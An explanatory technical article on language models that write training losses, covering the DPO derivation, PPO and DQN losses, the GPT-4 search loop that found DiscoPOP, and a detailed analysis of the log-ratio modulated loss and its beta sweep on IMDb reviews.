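# Language models that propose reinforcement learning and preference optimization losses

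## Losses, preference data and the idea of searching for a loss

A loss function, or loss, is a formula that a machine learning model minimizes during training. It measures how well the model's output fits the training data, with lower numbers for better output. People wrote nearly all the losses in common use by hand. Since 2024, several research groups have used language models to write them instead. The language model writes the code of a loss, a program trains another model with that loss and scores the result, and the language model receives the score and writes the next loss. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) used this procedure in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* to find DiscoPOP, a loss for training a language model on records of which of two answers people preferred. Other groups have tried the procedure in reinforcement learning, where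 a program learns by trial and error from rewards. This section covers hand-written losses first because the searches usually start from them and researchers judge the results against them.

### What a loss does in training

For example, a spam filter might have a single adjustable number, or parameter, w. It gives a certain spam message the score x = w, and a positive score means "spam". One standard loss is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−x)), which is 0.69 when w is 0. Training computes the slope of the loss with respect to w, here −0.5, and moves w in the direction that lowers the loss. With a step size of 1, w rises to 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.47. The next step is shorter because the slope has flattened to −0.38. A language model has billions of parameters, and its training averages slopes over many examples, but each step works the same way.

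The slope of the loss therefore steers training, and two losses that look similar near zero can differ further out. Suppose the score has reached 3. The logistic loss still has a slight downward slope (−0.05), so training keeps raising the score, by ever smaller amounts and without end. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − x), is flat beyond 1, so the message no longer affects training. The squared loss, (x − 1)², has a slope of +4 there, so training lowers the score back toward 1.

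### From preference pairs to DPO

Developers use preference data to make a language model's answers more helpful or less harmful. Each preference pair consists of a prompt x and two answers, one that a rater chose (y_w, for "win") and one that the rater rejected (y_l, for "lose"). The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. Developers first use the pairs to fit a reward model, which assigns each answer a number r(x, y), and then train the language model by reinforcement learning to produce answers with high rewards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a single loss can replace both stages. Their method, DPO, is the baseline for most of the searches on preference data, and its derivation takes four steps.

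It begins with the goal that RLHF already had:

maximize  E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training, and π(y|x) is the probability it gives to answer y. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy from before preference training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the answers that π produces. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as their probabilities diverge. The penalty keeps the model close to the reference because a reward model is reliable only on answers like those it learned from. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

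This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best model, π*, is the reference model with its probabilities shifted toward high-reward answers, and dividing by the sum Z(x) makes those probabilities add up to 1. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) give a short proof in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Dividing the goal by β and rearranging gives log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π*). Since log Z(x) doesn't depend on π, the maximum is where the divergence is zero, at π = π*. A smaller β shifts the probabilities further toward high reward. For example, if a prompt has only two possible answers, equally likely under the reference model, and their rewards differ by 1, the better answer gets a probability of 52% with β = 10, 73% with β = 1, and more than 99.99% with β = 0.1.

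The third step solves the same equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) runs over every possible answer, which makes it too expensive to estimate in practice. A preference pair, however, involves only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in the difference Z(x) cancels. What remains is βρ, with

ρ = log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))

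This log-ratio difference ρ measures how much more the trained model favors the chosen over the rejected answer than the reference model does.

Last comes an assumption about raters. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, puts the probability that a rater prefers y_w at σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). With βρ in place of the reward difference, the probability of the rater's actual choice is σ(βρ). Making the recorded choices as probable as possible means minimizing

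−log σ(βρ) = log(1 + e^(−βρ))

which is the logistic loss of the spam filter, with βρ as the score. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −42 and the rejected one −38, and that training has moved these to −40 and −41. Then ρ = 2 − (−3) = 5, and with β = 0.1 the loss is 0.47. At the start of training the model equals the reference, ρ is 0 and the loss is 0.69, whatever the pair.

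The gradient of the DPO loss pushes up the probability of the chosen answer and pushes down that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs the model still orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. In their tests, on models of up to six billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred DPO's output to the human-written summary about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's.

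### Other functions of βρ

The logistic function enters only in the last step of the derivation, so keeping βρ but replacing −log σ with another scalar function f gives a different preference loss, f(βρ). *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses this to place DPO and two other published methods in one family. The table gives the slope of each function at βρ = 0, where training starts, and at βρ = 3, where the model already clearly favors the chosen answer.

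| f(βρ) | Name of the function | Method | Slope at 0 | Slope at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log(1 + e^(−βρ)) | logistic loss | DPO | −0.5 | −0.05 |
| (βρ − 1)² | squared loss | IPO | −2 | +4 |
| max(0, 1 − βρ) | hinge loss | SLiC | −1 | 0 |

The squared loss addresses a specific problem with DPO. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, who introduced IPO (identity preference optimization), point out that if raters always prefer one answer to another, the difference in reward under the Bradley–Terry model must be infinite. DPO then pushes the rejected answer's probability toward zero however large β is, so β no longer keeps the model close to the reference. This can happen with real data because a pair with only a few judgments can easily look unanimous when the underlying preference is 80 to 20. IPO instead gives ρ a finite target, 1/β in the notation used here, so a larger β does keep the model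 closer to the reference. The supporting experiments involve only choices among three or four abstract actions, with no language model. They confirm the mathematics but don't show how much the problem affects ordinary fine-tuning, where developers can also stop training early.

SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) fits the table less exactly. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) used a hinge loss on the trained model's own log-probabilities, without a reference model, plus a separate term that keeps the model close to its earlier fine-tuning. The version with βρ inside the hinge comes from *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023). That paper describes DPO as logistic regression on preference data and SLiC as almost a support vector machine, the classifier for which the hinge loss is best known. Later papers, including that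 of Lu and colleagues, generally use "SLiC" to refer to this second version.

### Losses in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, such as a game or a simulated robot, and receives rewards. No one supplies the right action, so the loss is computed from the agent's own actions and rewards. The agent's policy π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and the advantage A estimates how much better that action turned out than the policy's average in that state. The basic policy-gradient loss is −log π(a|s) · A. Minimizing it makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

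The trouble starts when training takes many steps on the same batch of experience, because the policy can then change so much that it collapses. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dealt with this by changing the loss. PPO works with the ratio between an action's probability under the new policy and under the old one, and maximizes

min(ratio · A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

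where "clip" cuts the ratio off at the two limits. Take ε = 0.2 and a good action with A = 1. Once its probability has risen by 20%, the expression stops growing, the slope is zero and training has no reason to push further. For a bad action (A = −1) whose ratio has drifted up to 1.5, the minimum picks the unclipped value, −1.5, and training still corrects the mistake. In practice PPO adds a squared error for its estimates of future reward and often a bonus for randomness, each with its own coefficient. GRPO, a later relative of PPO for language models, keeps the clipped ratio.

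Schulman and colleagues measured the effect of clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result obtained. The clipped loss with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the unclipped loss averaged −0.39 because it did far worse than random on one task. A small change to the formula can therefore decide whether training works at all. The constant matters too. With ε = 0.3, the clipped loss averaged only 0.70, below four of the seven settings of a rival loss that used a KL penalty, so a search over formulas could reject a good one because its constant was poorly chosen.

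Other algorithms learn values first and derive behavior from them. The deep Q-network (DQN) of Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward after action a in state s, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. Its loss is the square of the temporal-difference error:

reward + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

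where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions available there. If a move earns 1 point, γ is 0.9 and the best next value is 10, the target is 10. A current estimate of 8 then has an error of 2 and a loss of 4. Unlike the labels in the spam example, this target comes from the network's own estimates and moves as the network learns. The loss therefore depends on machinery around it. Mnih and colleagues trained on random samples from a store of past experience, and the 2015 version of DQN, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts, also computed its targets with a frozen copy of the network.

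*Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) presents soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm designed for continuous actions such as the torques of a robot's joints. SAC rewards the agent for acting randomly as well as for succeeding. Its value loss is again a squared temporal-difference error. *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2019) writes the next state's value as the average of Q(s′, a′) − α · log π(a′|s′) over the policy's own actions, where α sets how much randomness counts.

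### Choosing a loss by its results

With so many workable formulas, it is natural to ask which one trains the best model. The losses' own values cannot settle the matter: divide the logistic loss by ten and every value drops, though no model has improved. The comparison has to use an outside measure of the trained model, such as a benchmark score or the reward an agent collects. This makes the search a problem on two levels. On the inner level, training adjusts the model's parameters to minimize a given loss f. On the outer level, the search looks for the f whose trained model scores highest:

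maximize over f:  score(model trained with f)

Each f under test is a candidate, the training it requires is an inner training run, and the single resulting number is the candidate's fitness. The inner level can use gradients, but when the candidates are pieces of code, the outer level has no gradient and must rely on the fitness of earlier candidates.

Testing a candidate loss requires training a model with it. Lu and colleagues evaluated about 100 losses in the search that led to DiscoPOP. For each one that passed a basic validity check, they fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter language model on preference pairs and had GPT-4 grade its answers to a fixed set of questions. In reinforcement learning, each training run must also simulate the environment. Because a search selects whatever happens to do well on its own measure, a fair evaluation of the winner requires held-out tasks that were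 not used to choose it.

Researchers searched for losses before language models could write them. One approach is to make the loss a neural network. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of finding such algorithms. Its examples include Learned Policy Gradient (2020), which replaces the whole policy update, and Learned Policy Optimization (2022), which replaces the part of PPO that restrains large updates. An outer loop tunes the network's weights, either by trying random variations and moving toward the better ones or by computing gradients through the inner training run. The resulting loss is hard to read. Symbolic search, a form of genetic programming, produces readable formulas by combining simple operations and changing them at random, but it needs many trials. The search that found Lion, an update rule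 for training neural networks, evaluated 30,000 candidates in a single run, even though it started from hand-written rules. Goldie and colleagues left direct symbolic search out of their experiments, partly because so many trials are impractical when each one means training an agent. They say that searches in which a language model proposes the candidates typically evaluate tens of them. Searching with so few candidates depends on the language model's suggestions being much better than random changes.

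## How the loop of proposing, training and scoring works

The search that produced DiscoPOP was one long exchange between GPT-4, which proposed losses, and a program that tested them. Sakana AI, which supported two of the researchers, describes language models in this role as "code-level mutation operators", meaning that they replace the random edits in an evolutionary search. The researchers also tried Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3, and both could generally write suitable losses. They chose GPT-4 to see what a leading model of the time could do.

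### What the proposer receives

GPT-4 first receives a system prompt, a standing instruction to act as a machine learning researcher testing losses for RLHF. It must reply in JSON, a text format that programs can read, with three fields: "thought" for the reasoning behind the proposal, "name" for the name of the loss, and "code" for a Python function. The prompt includes DPO as a filled-in example, and every later function must take the same inputs as DPO's: the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers under both the model being trained and the reference model.

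Because the function receives all four log-probabilities, it can compute losses outside the family f(βρ). For example, it can treat the chosen and rejected answers separately or use an average over the whole batch of pairs. GPT-4 can change only this function. The prompt fixes β at 0.05, and any other constants must be defined in the function's code.

Lu and colleagues also steer the proposer toward published work. In the prompt, they describe GPT-4 as "deeply familiar with binary classification losses from the literature" and ask it to cite earlier work where it can and to be creative. The procedure therefore encourages losses built from known parts, which matters for any claim about how new they are. They don't name the test that determines the score. They tell GPT-4 only that it will receive a fitness value, that this value measures the trained model's performance on some downstream task,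 and that higher is better.

The first message after the system prompt contains the code and fitness of four established losses: DPO's logistic loss (7.8875), the hinge loss (7.88125), IPO's squared loss (7.84) and a pairwise version of KTO (7.603). KTO, or Kahneman–Tversky optimization, is based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses. GPT-4 must then write a fifth loss. Starting from working losses is called a warm start.

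### From code to fitness

Before any training, the program runs a short unit test on the new function. Among other things, the test checks that the function returns one loss for each pair in a batch. If the test fails, the program sends GPT-4 the error message and asks for another proposal. In the one run that Lu and colleagues published in full, 4 of the 18 proposals failed, 3 of them because the code averaged over the batch and returned a single number.

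Passing the unit test means only that the code runs and its output has the right form. One proposal in the log attempted label smoothing, which trains a model toward slightly less than full certainty. The repaired code averages two terms, one that pulls σ(βρ) toward 0.9 and one that pulls it toward 0. Their average is lowest at σ(βρ) = 0.45, so training moves the model slightly toward the *rejected* answer. The function passed the test, and the model it trained scored 6.425, the lowest fitness in the log. GPT-4 then dropped label smoothing as a poor fit for RLHF, although the fault was in the code.

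A candidate that passes replaces DPO in a training recipe that Lu and colleagues adapted from the alignment handbook, Hugging Face's public code collection. With DPO, this recipe produces Zephyr 7B Gemma, a chat model that had the best MT-Bench score of any model its size when it came out. The inner training run starts from Gemma, Google's open model with seven billion parameters, after it has been fine-tuned on example conversations. The run adjusts all the parameters over two passes through about 7,000 preference pairs. Each step uses 128 pairs, so a run has just over 100 steps and takes about 30 minutes on eight A100 GPUs. The roughly 100 candidates in the search therefore needed about 50 hours of training.

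Every candidate loss is tested with the same β, learning rate and number of training passes, which makes the scores comparable. But these settings come from a recipe for DPO, so a loss that needs a different learning rate is at a disadvantage. The same problem arises with PPO's clipping constant.

The fitness is the trained model's average grade on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight areas, including writing, math and coding. GPT-4, which also proposes the losses, grades each answer from 0 to 10. There are 160 answers, so one more point on a single answer raises the fitness by 0.00625, which is the difference in fitness between the hinge and logistic losses in the opening message.

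GPT-4 receives this number and a request for the next loss, but not the trained model's answers, its scores by subject or information about how training progressed. All earlier proposals and scores stay in the conversation in chronological order, and GPT-4 chooses which of them to build on without a separate selection rule.

### The first steps of a logged run

The table shows the first five proposals in the published log. L and H stand for the logistic and hinge losses of βρ.

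| Step | Idea | Loss | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logistic loss with a fixed margin | −log σ(β(ρ − 0.1)) | 7.709 |
| 2 | Margin that depends on the pair | −log σ(β(ρ − m)) | 7.519 |
| 3 | Sum of logistic and hinge loss | L + H | 7.738 |
| 4 | The same sum with new weights | 2L + 0.5H | 7.856 |
| 5 | Weights that change with ρ | σ(−ρ)·L + σ(ρ)·H | 7.669 |

GPT-4 started from the logistic loss because it had the highest fitness of the four, and added a margin in the style of support vector machines. Simplified, the code is two lines:

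```
rho = (chosen - chosen_ref) - (rejected - rejected_ref)
loss = -logsigmoid(0.05 * (rho - 0.1))
```

Multiplied by β, the margin shifts the input of the logistic function by only 0.005, which changes the slope of the loss by at most half a percent. Yet the fitness was 0.18 lower than plain DPO's. Such a small change to the formula can hardly account for the drop, so most of it is probably due to chance in the training, in the model's answers or in GPT-4's grades. The loop can't separate chance from the effect of a new loss because it trains and scores each candidate only once.

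GPT-4 responded to the drop by making the margin adaptive. The new margin m is the absolute gap between the two answers' log-probabilities under the trained model, minus the same absolute gap under the reference model. Once the trained model gives the chosen answer the higher probability, m grows exactly as fast as ρ, so their changes cancel and the slope of the loss is zero. Pairs that the model orders correctly from the start therefore contribute nothing to training. The fitness dropped again, to 7.519.

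GPT-4's third proposal dropped adaptive margins and added the logistic and hinge losses together, with the rationale that the sum might keep the benefits of both. It scored higher than the two earlier margin losses. The fourth proposal changed only the constants, and the fitness rose to 7.856. At βρ = 0, where training starts, the total slope is −1.5 in both versions, but the hinge loss's share of it falls from two-thirds to one-third.

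The fifth proposal was based on annealing, the practice of changing a setting gradually during training. The loss was meant to be mostly logistic early on and mostly hinge later. Because loss functions in this setup don't receive the training step, GPT-4 used ρ as a stand-in for progress. The weight on the hinge loss is 0.5 at ρ = 0 and already 0.993 at ρ = 5, where βρ is only 0.25. After the fitness fell to 7.669, GPT-4 suggested that the switch may have been too abrupt, which fits these numbers. DiscoPOP uses the same pair of weights, but with the exponential loss in place of the hinge loss.

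In the rest of the log, GPT-4 usually adjusts its current loss function when the score rises and tends to try something else, often a named technique from another field, when the score falls. The seventh proposal uses focal loss, a technique from object detection that gives more weight to examples the model gets wrong, and the eighth uses temperature scaling, which comes from work on calibrating probabilities. The twelfth halves the weight of pairs with a negative ρ, on the theory that they may be outliers or errors. It scored 7.941 and was the only one of the 14 trained candidates in this log to beat DPO's 7.888.

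Lu and colleagues' graph of the run tracks the best score among the proposals so far. The line climbs through six losses, from the fixed margin to the twelfth proposal, but the first five score below the DPO loss included in the opening message to GPT-4. A second run, also shown as a graph, went from a smoothed hinge loss to an exponential loss, then to a mixture of exponential and logistic loss, and finally to a blend of logistic and hinge loss whose weights depend on the batch.

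### A cheaper trial on images

Each candidate takes half an hour on eight GPUs, so Lu and colleagues used a smaller problem for most of their experiments on the loop itself. The task was to classify images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. GPT-4 proposed about 30 losses. The researchers trained ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, with each loss for five epochs (passes through the training images) and used its accuracy on validation images as the fitness. The usual loss for this task is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The logistic loss is its two-class form.

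GPT-4 first proposed cross-entropy with label smoothing. It then tuned this loss, partly by temperature scaling, which divides the network's class scores by a constant before they become probabilities. Next it tried a form of squared error, which improved validation accuracy, and combining this with the smoothed cross-entropy brought a further clear gain. Lu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was combining complementary ideas rather than sampling at random from published losses. The order of the proposals supports the first part of this conclusion. However, the ingredients were all standard techniques, and GPT-4 had a large literature on image classification to draw on.

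Training for only five epochs could lead the search to favor losses that merely learn fast at the start. To check this, Lu and colleagues used the three best losses to train ResNet-18 again, along with two networks of different design, SimpleDLA and EfficientNetB0, for 100 epochs. They report that the losses still outperformed cross-entropy. These runs also used CIFAR-10, so they did not test the losses on a new task.

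One experiment removed the fitness scores from the messages sent to GPT-4, so it proposed losses without information on how earlier ones had performed. The search found fewer improvements and ended with a worse result, and Lu and colleagues observe that GPT-4 could no longer refine its ideas. This suggests that GPT-4 used the scores to improve its proposals rather than only reciting good losses from memory.

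Other changes to the loop had little effect, judging by averages over three runs for each setting:

- Sampling temperature, which controls how random GPT-4's output is, at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0.
- The history GPT-4 sees: every candidate in chronological order, or only the best ones, either sorted by score or unsorted.
- Whether the history includes the "thought" fields.
- Whether it includes failed code and error messages.

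Three runs per setting could easily miss a small effect. The result for "thought" indicates that GPT-4 doesn't need to reread its earlier reasons, but not whether writing a reason before the code makes the code better. For preference losses, Lu and colleagues mention only exploratory trials with the sampling temperature and with a history sorted from worst to best. Neither significantly improved the results. During a CIFAR-10 search, they also gave GPT-4 Turbo, which accepts images, plots of training and validation accuracy as a first try at richer feedback than a single number.

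### Choices in the design of a loop

The builders of such a loop must first decide what the language model may edit. Limiting it to a single function with fixed inputs makes its proposals easy to test and leaves the rest of the training program intact, but also confines the search to losses that can be computed from those inputs. Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, let the model edit the whole update rule of a reinforcement learning agent and prohibited standard parts such as the temporal-difference error, so that it could not simply return DQN.

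Researchers must also decide what information to give the proposer. If it gets only a score, it can tell that a loss failed but has to guess why, as GPT-4 did after its fifth proposal. In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a diagnosis of each training run from its learning curves and test results. Later proposals can draw on these diagnoses and on published papers.

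The loop also needs a way to keep earlier candidates. In a single conversation, the history grows with every proposal, and a misleading score stays in the model's context for the rest of the run. The alternative is to keep a pool of candidates, called a population, from which the program picks a starting point each time. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that works this way. AlphaEvolve draws one parent, favoring high fitness, has the language model modify the parent's code, and adds the new version to the pool if it is valid.

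Finally, the builders must decide how to divide the computing time among candidates. Lu and colleagues gave each valid candidate one full training run. In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) instead train each reinforcement learning algorithm for 50,000 steps, then give only the more promising ones longer runs of 200,000 and then a million steps. This lets them test many more candidates in the same computing time. Li and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the short first stage can discard an algorithm that learns slowly at first but would have finished ahead.

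## The log-ratio modulated loss, step by step

DiscoPOP is another name for the log-ratio modulated loss (LRML), one of seven losses that Lu and colleagues list as the best of their search. Its fitness of 7.916 ranked sixth among them, but they chose it because of its unusual shape and its consistently good results on other tasks. At the start of training, LRML pushes the model toward the rejected answer, whereas DPO, IPO and SLiC push it toward the chosen one.

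### The formula and the code

LRML is a weighted sum of two standard losses:

f(βρ) = (1 − σ(βρ/τ)) · log(1 + e^(−βρ)) + σ(βρ/τ) · e^(−βρ),  with τ = 0.05

The first is DPO's logistic loss and the second is the exponential loss. The weight σ(βρ/τ) lies between 0 and 1 and rises with ρ, so a pair that the model orders badly gets almost pure logistic loss and a pair that it orders well gets almost pure exponential loss. During the search β was also 0.05, which made the weight simply σ(ρ). GPT-4's code, slightly simplified, takes three lines:

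```
rho = (chosen - chosen_ref) - (rejected - rejected_ref)
w = sigmoid(rho)
loss = (1 - w) * -logsigmoid(0.05 * rho) + w * exp(-0.05 * rho)
```

The paper also misprints the formula twice. In the main text, the weight on the logistic loss first appears as σ − 1, which is negative, and then correctly as 1 − σ in the next line. In the appendix, a stray minus sign turns the exponential loss into e^(βρ). The code implements the formula above.

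The fifth proposal in the published log is LRML with the hinge loss in place of the exponential loss. It is almost the same function as LRML near ρ = 0, because 1 − x and e^(−x) both equal 1 and have a slope of −1 at x = 0. The two functions differ more further from 0, since the hinge loss becomes flat at ρ = 20 while the exponential loss keeps decreasing. The fifth proposal scored about 0.25 less than LRML, so either pairs with a large ρ account for the difference or much of it is chance.

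### Where the loss pushes, and how hard

The table compares LRML with DPO at β = 0.05. Training pushes the model toward the chosen answer where the slope is negative and toward the rejected one where it is positive.

| ρ | Weight on exponential loss | LRML | Slope of LRML | Slope of DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.00 | 0.974 | −0.031 | −0.031 |
| −2.37 | 0.09 | 0.786 | 0 | −0.026 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.808 | +0.033 | −0.026 |
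| 0 | 0.50 | 0.847 | +0.039 | −0.025 |
| 1.44 | 0.81 | 0.878 | 0 | −0.024 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.777 | −0.037 | −0.022 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.607 | −0.030 | −0.019 |

At ρ = 0 the two losses have equal weight, and LRML is 0.5 · 0.693 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.847. Its slope there has two parts. Both component losses fall as ρ rises, which contributes −0.05 · (0.5 · 0.5 + 0.5 · 1) = −0.0375. Increasing ρ also moves weight from the logistic loss (0.693) to the exponential loss (1) at a rate of 0.25 per unit of ρ, which contributes 0.25 · (1 − 0.693) = +0.077. The total slope is +0.039.

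GPT-4 also proposed CELL, a fixed half-and-half blend of the same two losses. With fixed weights, only the first part remains, so CELL always pushes toward the chosen answer. The reversal in LRML therefore comes entirely from the moving weight.

Since ρ is 0 for every pair at the start, the first gradient is DPO's gradient multiplied by −1.57. Lu and colleagues call this "negative gradients at the starting point". The formula's slope is positive there, so they seem to count the usual direction, toward the chosen answer, as positive.

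The reversal ends at two turning points. Below ρ = −2.37, where the model has moved clearly toward the rejected answer, LRML is nearly the same as DPO. The logistic loss suits this region because the exponential loss is much steeper for badly ordered pairs. At ρ = −100 its slope would be −7.4, about 150 times DPO's, so a few mislabeled pairs could dominate a batch.

The loss has a local minimum at ρ = −2.37 and a local maximum at ρ = 1.44, so between these points it pushes ρ down, which is the wrong direction. A pair that started at ρ = 0 and followed only its own slope would settle at the minimum, where the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one are about 11 times lower than under the reference model.

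Above ρ = 1.44, LRML pushes toward the chosen answer again, and soon harder than DPO. With x = βρ, the exponential loss has a slope of −e^(−x) and the logistic loss a slope of −e^(−x)/(1 + e^(−x)). Once the weight has shifted to the exponential loss, LRML's slope is therefore 1 + e^(−βρ) times DPO's, a factor of 1.6 at ρ = 10 and 1.08 at ρ = 50. The extra push relative to DPO is greatest for pairs just past the peak and fades as ρ grows, although Lu and colleagues write that the exponential term emphasizes larger differences more strongly.

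The appendix gives the turning points as βρ = −2.3714 and βρ = 1.44012, with losses of 0.786 and 0.878. These can't be values of βρ, because the formula gives a loss of 2.46 at βρ = −2.3714. The reported losses match the formula if these are values of ρ and β is 0.05. In terms of βρ, the valley is then at −0.119 and the peak at 0.072.

Because LRML rises at the starting point, some of the theory on preference training does not apply to it. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) analyzes why training on preference pairs can make the chosen answer less likely. Its analysis covers DPO, IPO, SLiC and several other losses, but assumes that the loss is decreasing around the starting point.

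### The problem with β

GPT-4's code multiplies ρ by β inside the two component losses but not inside the weight. In the derivation of DPO, β and ρ occur only as a product, so changing β only stretches or compresses the loss along the ρ axis. In the generated code, changing β also changes the loss's shape. The slope at ρ = 0 is 0.077 − 0.75β, which is positive at β = 0.05 but negative once β exceeds about 0.10. At β = 0.25 the valley and the peak have disappeared, and the loss pushes toward the chosen answer everywhere. At β = 0.01 the slope is +0.069, so the loss pushes away from the chosen answer almost 14 times as strongly as DPO pushes toward it.

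The search could not have exposed this defect because every inner training run used β = 0.05. Five of the seven listed losses, including LRML, did not multiply ρ by β before using it elsewhere, and one of the five, the policy focused loss, left β out entirely. Lu and colleagues repaired them afterwards by replacing the bare ρ with βρ/τ and setting τ to 0.05. The repaired losses are the same as the originals at β = 0.05, so the fitness scores still apply. But τ, and therefore the behavior of the loss at any other β, came from the researchers and not from GPT-4. They recommend that future searches require the proposer to multiply ρ by β before any other operation.

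The repaired loss depends only on βρ, so the peak is always 0.092 above the valley. The valley is at ρ = −0.119/β and the peak is at ρ = 0.072/β. A smaller β therefore widens the reversed stretch between them, and a pair's ρ has to change more to leave it.

### The sweep over β on film reviews

Lu and colleagues used the repaired code to test different values of β on IMDb film reviews. They started with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, already fine-tuned on such reviews, and trained it for three passes through a set of preference pairs. Given the first two to eight tokens of a review, the model had to continue it in a positive tone. A separate sentiment classifier supplied the reward, so the result doesn't depend on a language model's grades. They also measured the KL divergence from the reference model, which should stay low.

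They trained with nine values of β from 0.01 to 5. The table shows where the valley and the peak are under the repaired formula for some of these values.

| β | Valley (ρ) | Peak (ρ) | Training with LRML |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −11.9 | 7.2 | Stuck on mostly negative reviews |
| 0.025 | −4.7 | 2.9 | Converged |
| 0.05 | −2.4 | 1.4 | Converged |
| 1 | −0.12 | 0.07 | Converged |
| 2.5 | −0.05 | 0.03 | Collapsed |

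At β = 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1, LRML earned more reward than DPO with less divergence from the reference model. At 0.5 and 1, both losses moved the model further from the reference and earned less reward, but LRML generally stayed ahead. The higher divergence is odd, because a larger β is supposed to keep the model closer to the reference. Compared with the hinge loss and two other discovered losses, LRML earned only slightly more reward, at β = 0.05 and 0.1. Each plotted point averages ten rounds of text generation with different random seeds. Averaging reduces the randomness from generating reviews, but not from training, so slight differences are weak evidence that one loss is better.

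The failure at β = 0.01 fits the formula well. The model wrote mostly negative reviews, and its reward was only about 0.15. Lu and colleagues suspect that training got stuck in the valley. At this β, a pair in the valley has a ρ of −11.9, so the odds of the chosen answer have dropped by a factor of about 140,000. A model in that state is more likely to write the rejected reviews than the chosen ones, and in this task the rejected reviews are the negative ones.

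At β = 2.5 and 5, the loss spiked and the model then produced NaN ("not a number"), which usually indicates a numerical breakdown. Lu and colleagues attribute this to a large gradient in the reversed stretch and suggest gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update. The slope at ρ = 0 is large, +1.96 at β = 2.5, although DPO's slope also grows in proportion to β and is −1.25 at the same point.

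Numerical overflow is another possible cause. The exponential loss has a weight of practically zero for a badly ordered pair, but the code still computes e^(−βρ). Once βρ falls below about −88, this term overflows a 32-bit float and becomes infinity, and infinity times zero is NaN. With β = 2.5 this happens at a ρ of about −35, which a failing run could well reach, whereas β = 0.05 would require a ρ of about −1,770. If this is what happened, clipping alone would not reliably fix it, because the loss is already NaN.

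### Does the valley catch bad labels?

Lu and colleagues suggest that the valley may help by catching pairs with wrong or doubtful labels. To check, they looked at the IMDb training pairs and found that 1.35% were between the two turning points. The dataset includes a sentiment score for every review, so they could also measure the gap in sentiment between the two reviews in a pair. A small gap means the reviews are about equally positive, so the label carries little information.

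| Position of the pair | Share of training pairs | Average gap in sentiment score |
|---|---|---|
| Below the valley | 6.22% | 1.14 |
| Between valley and peak | 1.35% | 0.98 |
| Above the peak | 92.43% | 4.09 |

The published table has the first and last averages swapped. This must be an error, because the table also lists an average gap of 3.9 for all pairs outside the reversed stretch. The arrangement above gives 3.90, while the printed one would give 1.33.

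The trapped pairs have a much smaller gap than the whole set's average of 3.86, and Lu and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis. Correcting the two rows weakens that support, because the pairs below the valley are nearly as close as the trapped ones and there are more than four times as many of them. LRML treats these pairs as DPO does, pushing the model to fit their labels. So most of the close pairs that the model has failed to learn are outside the valley.

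A simpler explanation is that close pairs are hard to learn with any loss, so their ρ stays low. Counting the same pairs after training with DPO would help distinguish the two explanations, but Lu and colleagues don't report this count. A small gap also doesn't mean that the label is wrong. A more direct test would be to deliberately swap the labels of some pairs and check whether performance drops less with LRML than with DPO.

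The mislabeled turning points add some doubt about the count. If the researchers sorted the pairs by βρ and used −2.37 and 1.44 as limits, their interval was 20 times too wide. The true share of trapped pairs would then be at most 1.35%, and the average gap would be for a different group of pairs.

### How training gets past the peak

Every pair starts at ρ = 0, on a slope that leads down into the valley, but 92% of pairs in the IMDb data ended up beyond the peak. Lu and colleagues don't explain how the pairs got there. They say only that the unusual shape might help as a curriculum (an order in which a model learns from different examples) or as a source of randomness.

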